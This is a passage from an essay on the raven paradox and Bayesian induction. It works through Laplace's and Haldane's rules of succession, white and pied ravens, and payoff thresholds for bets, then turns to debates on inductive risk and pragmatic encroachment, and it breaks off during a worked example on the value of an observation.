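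This makes sense because some of those objects were probably ravens and might have been white. If she then remembers that none of them was a raven, the support disappears and her ticket is worth $9.50 again, because H doesn't affect her chance of encountering no ravens.

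## Compute the probability for the next raven and for all ravens

Most of the examples so far compared H with one or two rivals, such as the hypothesis that 80 per cent of ravens are black. Someone who has only counted ravens usually has no particular rival in mind. If H is false, the share of black ravens could be 99 per cent, 40 per cent or any other figure below 100, so the naturalist and the bettor both need a method that allows for every possible share.

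### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published the best-known method in 1774. He treated every possible share as equally likely beforehand, a uniform prior like Downey's. It follows that after n successes in a row, the next trial succeeds with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces two centuries of argument over this formula.

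The usual proof uses calculus, but it isn't needed. We pick a number at random between 0 and 1 and let it be the share of ravens that are black. Then we pick another random number for each raven, also between 0 and 1, and count the raven as black if its number is below the share. If the share is 0.8, each raven is black with probability 0.8.

Suppose the first n ravens are all black. Then the share is the largest of the n + 1 numbers so far. The next raven is non-black only if its own number is larger still, which makes it the largest of n + 2 numbers. Any of the n + 2 numbers is equally likely to be the largest, whatever order the earlier ones came in, so the probability of this is 1/(n + 2). Therefore

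P(next raven is black) = 1 − 1/(n + 2) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

The same reasoning covers longer runs. Before anyone has looked, n ravens are all black with probability 1/(n + 1), since the share has to be the largest of n + 1 numbers. For n + k ravens the probability is 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives

P(next k ravens are all black) = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1).

After 100 black ravens, the probability that the next one is black is 101/102, or 0.990. The probability that the next 100 are all black is 101/201, or 0.502, and for the next 10,000 it is 101/10,101, or 0.010. The formula for the next raven is the same as Carnap's qualified-instance confirmation.

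### What the rule takes for granted

Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise again tomorrow. He meant the calculation for someone who knows only how often the sun has risen. Later writers ridiculed him for it, but Zabell points out that Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs days and seasons.

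His English follower Augustus De Morgan was too generous in calling the rule's probabilities "merely minima", because other knowledge can lower them as well as raise them. Somebody who has seen 100 black ravens and then hears of a valley full of white ones should put the probability that the next raven she sees there is black below 0.990.

The uniform prior also gives contradictory probabilities when people describe colours in different ways. After 100 black ravens, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/102 that the next raven is not black. If we apply the rule separately to "white" and "brown", neither of which anyone has seen, it also gives 1/102 for each. The next raven is then white or brown with probability 2/102, which is twice the probability that it is not black. Carnap rejected the rule because of contradictions like this one.

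The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson avoided the contradiction in 1924 by fixing a list of alternatives in advance. With t alternatives, the probability of the one seen in all n observations is (n + 1)/(n + t). A bettor who recognises two colours, black and non-black, gets 0.990 after 100 black ravens. With ten colours on her list, she gets 101/110, or 0.918. The bettor still has to choose the list, but the choice matters less as the evidence grows. After 10,000 black ravens, the two probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.9991.

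The mathematician Bruno de Finetti explained in the 1930s why people with different priors come to agree like this. He assumed only that the bettor regards the ravens as *exchangeable*, meaning that the order of the colours in a sequence doesn't affect the probability she gives it. With almost any prior, a long enough record then brings her predictions close to the frequencies she has observed. A bettor with a long record therefore has to defend her assumption of exchangeability, but not her choice of a uniform prior.

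### Why all ravens get probability zero

In 1918 the English philosopher C. D. Broad considered a finite number of ravens, with none counted twice. He treated every possible number of black ravens as equally likely. After n ravens, all black, the probability that the next one is black is again (n + 1)/(n + 2), whatever the total number of ravens. Zabell notes that two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, had already found this in 1799.

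The total does matter to the naturalist. If there are N ravens and she has seen n of them, all black, H requires the other N − n to be black too. Putting k = N − n into the formula gives

P(H) = (n + 1)/(N + 1).

After 100 black ravens, the probability of H is 0.50 if there are 200 ravens altogether and about 0.0001 if there are a million. The bettor's probability that the next raven is black is 0.990 in both cases.

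Carnap's system gives a similar result, except that the total, N, is the number of all objects. If being a raven and being black are the only two properties, and none of the s objects seen so far is a white raven, the probability of H is (s + 3)/(N + 3). In a universe of a million objects, this is about 0.0001 after 100 black ravens have been seen. Seeing 900 white shoes as well raises it almost tenfold, to about 0.001, while the probability that the next raven is black stays at 0.990. The probability of H shrinks as N grows, and in an infinite universe it is zero however many black ravens have been seen.

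One way to see why is to build up an endless run of black ravens one at a time. Under Laplace's rule, the first is black with probability 1/2, the second with probability 2/3 if the first was, the third with probability 3/4, and so on. The probability of the whole run is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × …

After m ravens the product is 1/(m + 1), which falls towards zero as m grows. The chance that the next raven is not black shrinks with each black raven, but too slowly for an endless run of black ravens to have a probability above zero.

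A uniform prior gives H a probability of zero from the start. It assigns a probability of 1 per cent to shares of black ravens between 99 and 100 per cent, but zero to a share of exactly 100 per cent, and Bayes's theorem can't raise a probability of zero. Zabell observes that this prior is not neutral, since it amounts to being certain that H is false. Someone who is undecided about H should not use it to find out whether H is true.

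### The proposed repairs

De Morgan accepted that a universal law has zero probability. He held in 1838 that no finite experience can make it at all probable that the future will always match the past. Carnap likewise thought people could do without probable laws, because they could predict the next case directly. This is enough for someone betting only on the next raven, but it doesn't help a naturalist who wants to know whether all ravens are black.

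*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* describes two other solutions. The first is to replace "all" with "nearly all". Under Laplace's prior, the hypothesis that at least 99 per cent of ravens are black has a probability of 1 per cent at first, 64 per cent after 100 black ravens, and more than 99.99 per cent after 1,000. This hypothesis is probably more useful to anyone interested in real birds. The second solution is to give H a positive prior probability.

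Several logicians reached the same result by changing Carnap's assumptions. The zero comes from Johnson's *sufficientness postulate*, which makes the probability of a colour depend only on how many ravens the observer has seen and how many had that colour. If ravens might be black, brown or white, the chance that the next one is white must then be the same after 100 black ravens as after 50 black and 50 brown ones. That seems wrong, because an unbroken run of one colour suggests that all ravens may be the same colour, while a mixed record rules this out.

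In the 1960s and 1970s, Jaakko Hintikka and others let predictions depend also on how many different kinds have turned up so far. Universal laws then have a positive probability as long as the evidence is uniform. Zabell (1996) made a smaller change in *Confirming universal generalizations*, altering the postulate only enough to remove the zero probability for universal laws. His system is otherwise the same as Carnap's.

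In *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, Holm (2013) instead corrects the inductive method as evidence comes in. Carnap described a family of methods that differ in how quickly they move from the starting probabilities towards the observed frequencies. Under Holm's rule, an infinite stream of uniform evidence keeps a positive probability, and so does the corresponding law, even in an infinite domain.

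For this to work, the chances of an exception have to fall faster than Laplace's 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If they fall as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, an endless run has a probability of

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2.

The product is the probability of the run before anyone looked. So although Holm's rule is about how to learn, adopting it also commits a person to giving H a non-negligible probability in advance.

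One way to set H's starting probability is to use a prior named after the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It gives some weight to every pattern that a computer program could produce, and more weight to patterns that need only a short program. "Black every time" needs a very short one. Li argues in *How to confirm "all ravens are black"?* that this prior can confirm H in any computable world where all ravens are black. But nobody can calculate the prior exactly, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) acknowledges as the main difficulty with Solomonoff's method.

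### Starting H at 50 per cent

The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a much simpler approach in 1932. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) explain his idea in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* with a prior that gives H a probability of 50 per cent and spreads the other 50 per cent evenly over all the possible shares, as Laplace did.

If H is true, n black ravens in a row are certain. If it is false, their probability is 1/(n + 1). The likelihood ratio is therefore n + 1, and since the odds on H started at 1, they are now n + 1 as well. This gives

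P(H) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

The next raven can be an exception only if H is false, which has probability 1/(n + 2). In that case Laplace's rule gives an exception a probability of 1/(n + 2). Multiplying the two,

P(next raven is black) = 1 − 1/(n + 2)².

After 100 black ravens, H has a probability of 0.990, and the next raven is black with probability 0.9999. The formula for the probability of H is the same as Laplace's formula for the next raven, so the two probabilities are easy to confuse. The abstract of the paper by Wagenmakers and colleagues mistakenly gives this model's formula for the next raven as the probability of the universal law, but the paper's derivation is correct.

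The table shows how much the other figures depend on the starting probability of H. Those figures are all for someone who has seen 100 ravens, all black.

| H at the start | H now | Next raven black | Next 100 all black | Next 10,000 all black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.502 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 0.505 | 0.995 | 0.754 | 0.510 |
| 50% | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 0.995 | 0.990 |

Two people who disagree completely about H can nearly agree about the next raven, but not about the next 10,000, because the claim that those will all be black is almost as strong as H itself. The statistician Harold Jeffreys complained that Laplace's rule gives only an even chance that a run of successes will continue for just over its own length again. He said this did not match his own state of belief "or anybody else's". Someone who starts with a probability of 50 per cent for H and then sees ten black ravens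 gives a probability of 0.96 that the next eleven will be black, compared with 0.5 under Laplace's rule.

The result also depends on what she expects if H is false. In that case, Haldane's prior makes a world with hardly any black ravens as likely as one with hardly any white ones, so a run of black ravens very quickly refutes most of the alternatives. Fitelson and Hawthorne thought it more realistic that most ravens would be black even if H were false. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a more general formula that allows for this. If she expects an average of 95 per cent of ravens to be black when H is false, 100 black ravens raise the probability of H from 50 to only 86 per cent. The next raven is still black with probability 0.9989, so the naturalist's answer again changes far more than the bettor's.

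This prior gives a probability of 50 per cent to the claim that the share of black ravens is 100 per cent, which is weaker than H. In an endless series of ravens, the share could be 100 per cent even if finitely many were white, because they would not change the long-run frequency. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that there could even be infinitely many white ravens, if they became rare enough. To give H itself a probability of 50 per cent, a prior has to put that probability on the series in which every raven is black.

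### White ravens

The answer to the naturalist's question is that H is false, because a white raven with blue eyes hatched on Alaska's Kenai Peninsula in the spring of 2023. It spent the following winter in Anchorage. It was a common raven with leucism, a condition in which a bird lacks much of its normal pigment. The reported chance of a bird hatching like this is about 1 in 30,000.

If one raven in 30,000 is white, 100 ravens picked at random are all black 99.7 per cent of the time. Someone who used Haldane's prior would therefore probably see only black ravens and become 99 per cent sure, wrongly, that all ravens are black. But her probability that the next raven is black, 0.9999, would be much closer to the true figure of 0.99997 than the 0.990 from Laplace's rule.

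Now imagine a record of 30,000 ravens that matches the reported rate exactly, with 29,999 black birds followed by a white one. Just before the last bird, H stands at 0.99997 under Haldane's prior. The white raven reduces it to zero. From then on only the Laplace part of the prior is left, and the next raven is black with probability

(29,999 + 1)/(30,000 + 2) = 0.9999.

This puts the chance of a non-black raven at about 1 in 15,000, twice the rate in the record. Laplace's rule in effect adds one imaginary black raven and one imaginary non-black raven to the observed ravens, and here the imaginary non-black one doubles the number of exceptions. The difference is negligible for a single bet, but rare exceptions matter over longer runs. The probability that the next 100 ravens are all black is 0.993, but for the next 10,000 it is only 0.56.

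### Which ravens the next one belongs with

The figure of 0.9999 is right only if the next raven comes from the same population as the 30,000. In practice, as Zabell remarks, people see only the ravens in their own neighbourhood. If learning where, when or how she will meet the next raven would change the bettor's probability that it is black, she can't treat it as exchangeable with the ravens already recorded.

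A bettor in Anchorage in the winter of 2023–24 should have made this check. Suppose 300 ravens, including the white one, foraged in its part of the city, and each was equally likely to be the next she saw. The probability of a black raven was then 299/300, or about 0.997, and a white one was about a hundred times as likely as the general rate suggests. A white one was even more likely to be the next raven photographed, since over 27,000 people joined a Facebook group for sightings of the bird and a retired detective took more than 10,000 pictures of it. Nobody has documented a sighting since April 2024, so a bet on black there would be much safer now.

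White plumage may also run in families. The Anchorage raven was one of seven siblings, of which one had white feathers on its chest and another had reddish feathers on its head. A rate of 1 in 30,000 would be a poor guide to the colour of those parents' next chick.

The assumed rate of black ravens would once have been wrong for the whole raven population of the Faroe Islands, in the North Atlantic. Some of the ravens there were pied, with large patches of white on the head, wings and belly. This was a regular colour form of the local raven, found only in the Faroes. The traveller Carl Julian von Graba saw ten pied ravens in 1828 and described them as quite common, though less numerous than the black ones.

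Suppose a visitor in 1828 arrives with the record of 30,000 ravens from elsewhere. Of the first ten ravens she sees on the islands, eight are black and two are pied. If she adds them to her record, Laplace's rule still gives

30,008/30,012 = 0.9999

for the next one. If she uses only the ten Faroese birds, it gives 9/12, or 0.75. Her long record makes the first figure look far better founded, but almost all of it is about ravens that she is not going to meet. The second figure is rough, and it is still the better one to bet on.

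Knowing the place is not enough either. People shot pied ravens because collectors paid well for them, and the last confirmed one died in 1902. A visitor today who relied on a count from 1828 would expect far too many pied ravens. Counting the Faroese ravens in museums would also mislead her, because collectors sought out pied ones, and sixteen of those specimens survive. The pied pattern was probably recessive, so black ravens on the islands may still carry the genes for it, and another pied raven could hatch.

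Narrowing the population leaves fewer past cases to learn from. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* illustrates this with a horse race. It makes no sense to judge a horse's chances by counting all its past races equally, because races on the same track against the same rivals are more relevant. But the weather and the horse's age matter too, and once a bettor has allowed for everything, no earlier races are left to compare. Similarly, a bettor who insists on ravens exactly like the next one will have none in her record.

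A version of this problem arises when Wagenmakers and colleagues apply Haldane's rule to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers had checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and the researchers think this makes it highly likely that a given, vastly larger even number satisfies it, even if the conjecture is false. But the checked numbers are the smallest ones, not a random sample, just as a birdwatcher's ravens are the nearest ones. The prediction may well be right, since larger even numbers tend to have more pairs of primes that could add up to them, but that reason comes from number theory, not from how many numbers have been checked.

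### Arctic ravens

Barry Ward describes a researcher who goes to the Arctic because many animals there are white, so she may find ravens that differ from the ones in her record. In *Resolving the Raven Paradox*, Ward objects that the usual probability models include only whether each object is a raven and whether it is black. Someone using them would not register that a raven was from the Arctic.

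Ward compares good scientific practice with *stratified sampling*, in which a researcher divides the population into groups that may differ and samples each group separately. Suppose a bettor has seen 1,000 British ravens, all black, and no Arctic ones. Laplace's rule gives 0.999 for the next British raven. If she treats the Arctic as a completely separate case, it gives 0.5 for the next Arctic raven. And if there is a 5 per cent chance that the next raven is from the Arctic, her overall probability that it is black is

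0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.974.

With another 1,000 black ravens from Britain this rises only to 0.9745, since almost all of the remaining risk is in the Arctic.

Treating the Arctic as completely separate goes too far, though. British ravens are some guide to Arctic ones, because ravens everywhere are closely related. Say she is 90 per cent sure that the share of black ravens is the same in both places, and otherwise has no idea what it is in the Arctic. For a raven that she knows is from the Arctic, her probability becomes

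0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.949.

The 90 per cent is a judgement about how climate affects plumage, and counting British ravens doesn't change it. However many she sees, even if all are black, her probability that the Arctic raven is black can't rise above 0.95.

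## Use the payoff to set the claim and the threshold

A probability of 0.949 that an Arctic raven is black is easily high enough for some bets and far too low for others. The bettor has to read her ticket before using the number, because the payoff determines which claim she needs a probability for and how high that probability must be.

### Four tickets on the same ravens

Suppose she has seen 100 ravens, all black, and has never heard of the white one in Alaska. A dealer offers her four tickets, each paying at most $1,000. The table gives each ticket's fair price (its average payout) under Laplace's uniform prior and under Haldane's prior, which gives H an initial probability of 50 per cent.

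| Ticket | Uniform prior | Haldane's prior |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 if the next raven is black | $990.20 | $999.90 |
| $10 for each black raven among the next 100 | $990.20 | $999.90 |
| $1,000 if the next 100 ravens are all black | $502.49 | $995.12 |
| $1,000 if there is never an exception | $0 | $990.20 |

Two of these tickets cover the same hundred ravens, but under the uniform prior the one that pays by the bird is worth almost twice as much as the all-or-nothing one. A single white raven would cost her $10 on the first ticket and $1,000 on the second. So the probability she needs depends on how the ticket pays, as well as on which ravens it covers. If the dealer pays by the bird, she needs only the probability that a single raven is black, but if he pays all or nothing, she needs the much lower probability that all hundred are.

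Nobody could ever collect on the ticket on H, because there might always be another raven to check. The dealer could instead sell the opposite ticket, which pays $1,000 if anyone ever finds an exception. Under Haldane's prior, this ticket is worth $9.80, assuming that any exception would eventually be found. The Alaskan raven would have made it pay out in 2023. A publisher whose field guide describes ravens as "always black" is in much the same position as a dealer who has sold this ticket.

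### When a bet is worth taking

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, considers a decision that depends on whether the ice on a lake will bear a skater. She is four times as confident that it will hold as that it won't, and a friend offers her an even bet of $1 that it will. Weighting each result by her confidence gives 4 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 3, which beats the zero from declining, so she should bet. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, she should also skate. She can't adjust the stakes to suit her confidence, since she can't choose to fall only partly in. But a racegoer can't adjust the bookmaker's odds either, and both can only accept or decline what is offered.

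For a bet on a raven, let g be what the bettor gains if it is black, l what she loses if it isn't, and p her probability that it is black. Her expected gain is pg − (1 − p)l. This is above zero if p(g + l) is more than l, so she should take the bet if

p > l/(g + l).

The right-hand side is the payoff threshold. A ticket that costs $8 and pays $10 has a threshold of 8/(2 + 8), or 0.8. The threshold can be very low. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates insists that people should seek knowledge even if they may never find it. Jeffrey, for amusement, gives knowledge a utility of 1,000 and finds that seeking it is then rational even if the chance of success is only 0.001.

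Suppose the bettor wins $1 if the next raven is black and loses $200 if it isn't. She should accept the bet only if her probability that the raven is black is above a threshold of 200/201, or about 0.995. After 100 black ravens, her probability under the uniform prior is 0.990, so she should decline because she would lose an average of 97 cents per bet. Under Haldane's prior it is 0.9999, so she should accept because she would gain an average of 98 cents. Under either prior, she would buy a $9 ticket that pays $10 if the next raven is black.

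Under the uniform prior, she breaks even after seeing 199 black ravens and should take the bet once she has seen 200. The table shows how many black ravens she must see, with none of another colour, before each bet is worth taking.

| Loss risked to win $1 | Threshold | H starts at 0 | H starts at 1% | H starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 0.9 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| $200 | 0.995 | 200 | 99 | 13 |
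| $10,000 | 0.9999 | 10,000 | 946 | 99 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 9,900 | 999 |

If H starts with a probability of zero, she needs to have seen one black raven for every dollar she risks. If it starts at 50 per cent, she needs roughly the square root of that number, because she loses only if H is false and the next raven is not black. So the universal hypothesis can matter a great deal to someone betting on one raven, provided she could lose much more than she could win.

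This works against her if she is wrong about H. Suppose that one raven in 30,000 is white, as the reported rate suggests. Someone with Haldane's prior who sees 999 ravens will find them all black about 97 per cent of the time. She will then risk $1,000,000 to win $1, and lose an average of about $32 per bet. Before betting at such odds, she ought to have some reason besides her count of ravens to believe H.

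Even at fixed odds, whether to bet depends on the claim. After 100 black ravens, someone with Haldane's prior should risk $200 to win $1 on a bet that the next raven will be black. She should also take those odds on the next hundred all being black, but only barely, because the probability is 0.9951 and her average gain is 2 cents. She should not take them on H, which has a probability of 0.990.

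All this treats a dollar lost as being as bad as a dollar won is good. Jeffrey points out that this fails for large sums, since a person of moderate means might bet $1 against $1 but not $1,000 against $1,000. For such sums, the formula should use utilities instead of dollars. Suppose the bettor has $400 and logarithmic utility, so that each halving of her money is equally bad for her. Her threshold for risking $200 to win $1 rises from 0.9950 to 0.9964, and under the uniform prior she should wait for 277 black ravens instead of 200.

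The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule for people who think that no prior can be justified. The rule is to choose the policy whose worst average loss is smallest. Never betting has a worst average loss of zero, whereas betting after any given number of black ravens loses money on average in some possible world, such as one where 99 per cent of ravens are black. So under Wald's rule the bettor should refuse the $200 bet even after a million black ravens. Jeffrey calls the rule a counsel of extreme pessimism, since it amounts to assuming that things are arranged as badly as possible for each person. He grants that such caution is sometimes wise, but says nobody has explained when.

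### Hempel's complaint

Someone might argue that if the payoff determines which claim matters, it also determines what counts as evidence. On this view, a white shoe is no evidence for H because people who care about H care about ravens. In 1945 Hempel objected to a similar proposal, that "all ravens are black" is tacitly restricted to ravens, so that only ravens can confirm it. He said that this confuses "logical and practical considerations". He also said that scientists never state such restrictions, and that they freely use contraposition, which would be invalid if a claim and its contrapositive covered different things.

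Peden agrees with Hempel about this. He argues that his own solution avoids the objection because it distinguishes the two wordings only by the predictions they suggest, and so leaves contraposition valid.

Peden gives a similar answer to the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who objected that scientists don't test "all non-black things are non-ravens" by examining non-black things. He replies that ornithologists don't look for black ravens to test H, either. Whether a test is worth running depends on its cost and on what people could do with the result, so a claim may be testable even if testing it would waste money.

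The bettor doesn't need a special reading of H, because her ticket is about a different claim. Hempel's complaint would apply to her only if she thought that buying or selling the ticket changed the evidence a shoe provides about H. The calculation for the white shoe in the two small worlds didn't involve anyone's winnings.

### Accepting a hypothesis

Practical considerations seem harder to keep out when a scientist has to decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that making this decision is part of a scientist's job and requires ethical judgement. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand a high probability before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient,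 but we can accept a lower one for the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Philosophers now call the risk of such mistakes *inductive risk*. If accepting a hypothesis is like taking a bet, Rudner's point follows from the threshold formula, because a larger l requires a larger p.

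Jeffrey wrote his paper in reply, at Hempel's suggestion. He agreed that the consequences of error should affect decisions, but denied that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it quite probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus. That may be probable enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine, so whether the scientist accepts or rejects it, her decision will be wrong for one of them. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone who needs a looser one. But if she gives them both the probability, each can apply their own threshold.

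Jeffrey thought the problem was worse for scientific laws, because people rely on a law in so many different decisions that the harm from wrongly accepting it has no single value. H is a claim of this kind. People can make different bets even on the next-raven prediction. A probability of 0.990 is high enough for someone betting at even odds but too low for someone risking $200 to win $1.

Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should report only probabilities. He replied that a scientist who determines that the probability is p thereby accepts the hypothesis that it is p. Jeffrey answered that it is no more a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics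 list Maxwell's equations without giving their probabilities.

Jeffrey's answer works for someone who only has a degree of confidence. The skater can be fairly sure of the ice without accepting any theory about how sure she is. But publishing a figure is an action, and the naturalist has to choose which one. After 100 black ravens she could report the probability that the next is black as 0.990 or 0.9999, depending on her prior, and her choice would determine whether a reader takes the $200 bet. Rudner is right that she ought to think about that effect. She can leave the decision to her readers by reporting what she saw and how the probability depends on the prior.

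Advisers may not have that option. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Part of her argument is about the form in which these scientists have to report their results. If the naturalist had to describe a probability of 0.990 as either "likely" or "almost certain", for instance, she could not choose without some idea of what her readers would do with it.

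### Stakes and knowledge

Several philosophers have gone further than Rudner and argued that the stakes can affect what a person knows, a view called *pragmatic encroachment*. Lloyd (2026), in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, illustrates it with two sandwiches that look almost the same. The host remembers putting the nut-free one on the right, and ordinarily we would say she knows which is which. Then she learns a guest has a severe peanut allergy. Defenders of this view say she may no longer know, because she needs stronger evidence when somebody's life is at risk.

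They often support this with the principle that someone who knows a claim can appropriately act as if it is true. Suppose the bettor thinks the next raven is black with probability 0.990. She can appropriately act as if it will be black when she bets at even odds, but not when she stands to lose $200 to win $1. The principle then implies that she doesn't know it will be black when she faces the $200 bet, even if she would have known it at even odds after seeing the same ravens.

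Evidentialists, who hold that what we should believe depends only on our evidence, reply that the host still knows which sandwich is nut-free. Her evidence is the same as before, but she ought to act differently. Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, reports two further replies. Jessica Brown rejects the principle because a surgeon who has studied a patient's chart may know which kidney to remove and still be right to check again before operating. Timothy Williamson suggests that people in high-stakes cases may know the claim without knowing that they know it, and that others judge this gap more harshly when a mistake would be serious.

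Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) look for a position in between in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*. They also let practical factors shift a threshold for belief, but they do so as permissivists, who think the same evidence can make more than one attitude reasonable. A cautious bettor can then reasonably suspend judgement where a bolder one believes.

The stakes do seem to affect how people talk. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, found that raising the stakes makes people more likely to take back a claim that they or somebody else knows something. This is evidence about when people are willing to use the word "know". Evidentialists could explain it by saying that nobody wants to be blamed for a disaster.

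High stakes are also hard to define. Kim describes a proposal, which Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne examined, to measure stakes by the largest difference a choice could make in any one state of the world. By this measure, risking $200 to win $1 has the same stakes as risking $1 to win $200, but the threshold is 0.995 for the first bet and 0.005 for the second. Baumann (2024), in *What's A(t) Stake?*, distinguishes three kinds of stakes, which attach to events, knowledge and actions. The bettor doesn't need to measure stakes, because she needs only the ratio of her possible loss to her possible gain.

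She may also face several bets at once. Kim reports an objection from Baron Reed and Keith DeRose that someone in two practical situations at the same time might both know and not know the same thing. *Pragmatic encroachment and the threshold problem* discusses such cases as ones that defenders of the view have to handle. They resemble Jeffrey's vaccine example, except that the doctor and the vet are the same person. A bettor with a probability of 0.990 can take the even bet and decline the $200 one without deciding whether she knows what colour the raven will be.

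### Could the stakes change the evidence itself?

In all these cases the stakes change at most how much evidence is enough. Kim also describes a more radical view, on which the stakes change how strong the evidence is. He warns that this view might leave nothing purely epistemic, meaning concerned only with truth and evidence. It would also cause trouble for anyone who uses the threshold formula, which already allows for the $200 loss. A bettor who also lowered her probability from 0.9999 to 0.99 out of worry about the loss would count it twice and turn down a good bet.

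Weatherson (2024), in *Evidence*, argues that what a person's evidence includes can depend on her interests. In his example, Parveen is surprised to see Rahul in a restaurant, where conditions for recognising people aren't perfect. Ordinarily we would still count his being there as part of her evidence. She then plays a game in which she chooses one of two sentences and wins a prize if she correctly judges whether it is true. The red sentence is that two plus two equals four, and the blue one is that Rahul is in the restaurant. According to *Evidence*, the only rational play is to choose the red sentence and call it true. If Rahul's presence were still part of her evidence, choosing the blue sentence would be rational too, so her evidence must have changed when she started to play.

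Suppose a bettor with Haldane's prior has seen 100 black ravens and a distant white bird that she took for a gull. All things considered, she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it was a raven. If she ignores this chance and treats "every raven I have seen was black" as her evidence, her probability that the next raven is black is 0.99990. If she allows for it, the probability is 0.99971. Either way, she should be willing to risk $200 to win $1. But if the bet is $10,000 to win $1, she will expect to gain 4 cents if she ignores the white bird and to lose about $1.89 if she allows for it.

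There was always a 1 per cent chance that the white bird was a raven, and she could round it down to zero in the $200 bet, where the odds were less extreme, but not in the $10,000 one. This description is simpler than saying, as Weatherson could, that her evidence settled the bird's identity in the first bet but not in the second. The same goes for Parveen, who should choose the sum if she is even slightly less sure about Rahul than about arithmetic. People have to take some things for granted, and it makes sense to take fewer for granted when a mistake would cost more. Higher stakes are therefore a good reason to calculate more carefully, but they are not part of the evidence.

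### What degrees of confirmation are for

If the bettor needs only a probability and a threshold, she may have no use for confirmation. Brössel and Huber (2014), in *Bayesian Confirmation*, argue that confirmation is useless as a guide to belief. To know whether a black raven confirms H, we need to know how probable H is with and without the observation. But then we already know how strongly to believe H, and saying that the observation confirms H adds nothing.

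They consider the reply that confirmation might depend on probabilities separate from anyone's degrees of belief. They object that philosophers who have proposed such probabilities haven't given enough reason to think they exist, and compare appealing to them to bringing in a *deus ex machina*.

In *What Is Bayesian Confirmation for?*, Bradley (2018) answers that people often know that evidence confirms a hypothesis without knowing the exact probabilities. Suppose someone gave Einstein's theory of relativity a probability of 0.5 in 1918, then learned about the photographs of the 1919 eclipse. If we know only that the photographs confirmed the theory for her, we can infer that her probability should have risen above 0.5. Bradley adds that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. To explain why a square peg doesn't fit a round hole, it is better to mention its shape than to describe every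 molecule.

A bettor sometimes needs to know only the direction of the change. If she was already going to take the bet and new evidence makes a black raven more probable, she can go ahead without recalculating. If her probability was below the threshold, she has to find out how much it has risen. She also has to check that the evidence confirms the claim she is betting on. In one version of the two small worlds, the white shoe confirmed H but made a ticket on the next raven a bad buy.

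Brössel and Huber also consider using confirmation to choose experiments. They take a standard measure of how strongly a result E supports H,

[P(E | H) − P(E | not-H)] / [P(E | H) + P(E | not-H)],

and define an experiment's expected value as the average of this measure over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. But they think that Bayesians have ruled this use out, because Bayesians want old evidence to confirm hypotheses too. Physicists took Mercury's orbit as strong evidence for general relativity although they had known about it for years. An experiment can't provide support by telling people something they already know, so a measure that credits old evidence is the wrong one for choosing experiments.

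Bradley replies that Bayesians can want an account of both kinds of support. They don't restrict confirmation to what people already know. Even before anyone throws a die, everyone would agree that an even result would confirm that it landed on a six.

Bradley is right about this, but Brössel and Huber's formula has a different problem. Suppose H has a probability of 0.5, and 80 per cent of ravens are black if it is false. A raven picked at random is black with probability 0.9, which gives support of 0.11, and white with probability 0.1, which gives −1. The average is exactly zero, although looking at the raven would be informative. The average is zero for any experiment if H starts at 0.5, and negative for every informative experiment if H starts lower. The formula measures the expected support for H, but it should measure how much the observer can expect to learn.

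Ignoring the minus sign fixes this and gives the raven a value of 0.2. But the measure still leaves out the payoff, so looking at the raven has the same value whether the observer has $200 at stake on the next one or nothing.

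## Choose which observation is worth making

To decide whether a look at a raven is worth paying for, a bettor needs a measure that includes her winnings, such as the difference between what she expects to win if she looks first and what she expects to win if she decides straight away.

Imagine a world that contains 10 ravens and 490 other things, none of which is black. Either all the ravens are black (H) or exactly half of them are, and the bettor thinks these equally likely. Somebody will pick one of the ten ravens at random. If she bets on black, she wins $1 if it is black and loses $4 if it isn't. Her payoff threshold is 4/5, or 0.8, but her probability of a black raven is only

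0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75,

so she should decline.

Now suppose she can first look at a raven picked at random from the same ten. It will be black with probability 0.75. If it is, the probability of H rises to 2/3, and the probability that the raven in the bet is black rises to 5/6. She should then take the bet, with an expected gain of

5/6 × $1 − 1/6 × $4 = $1/6,

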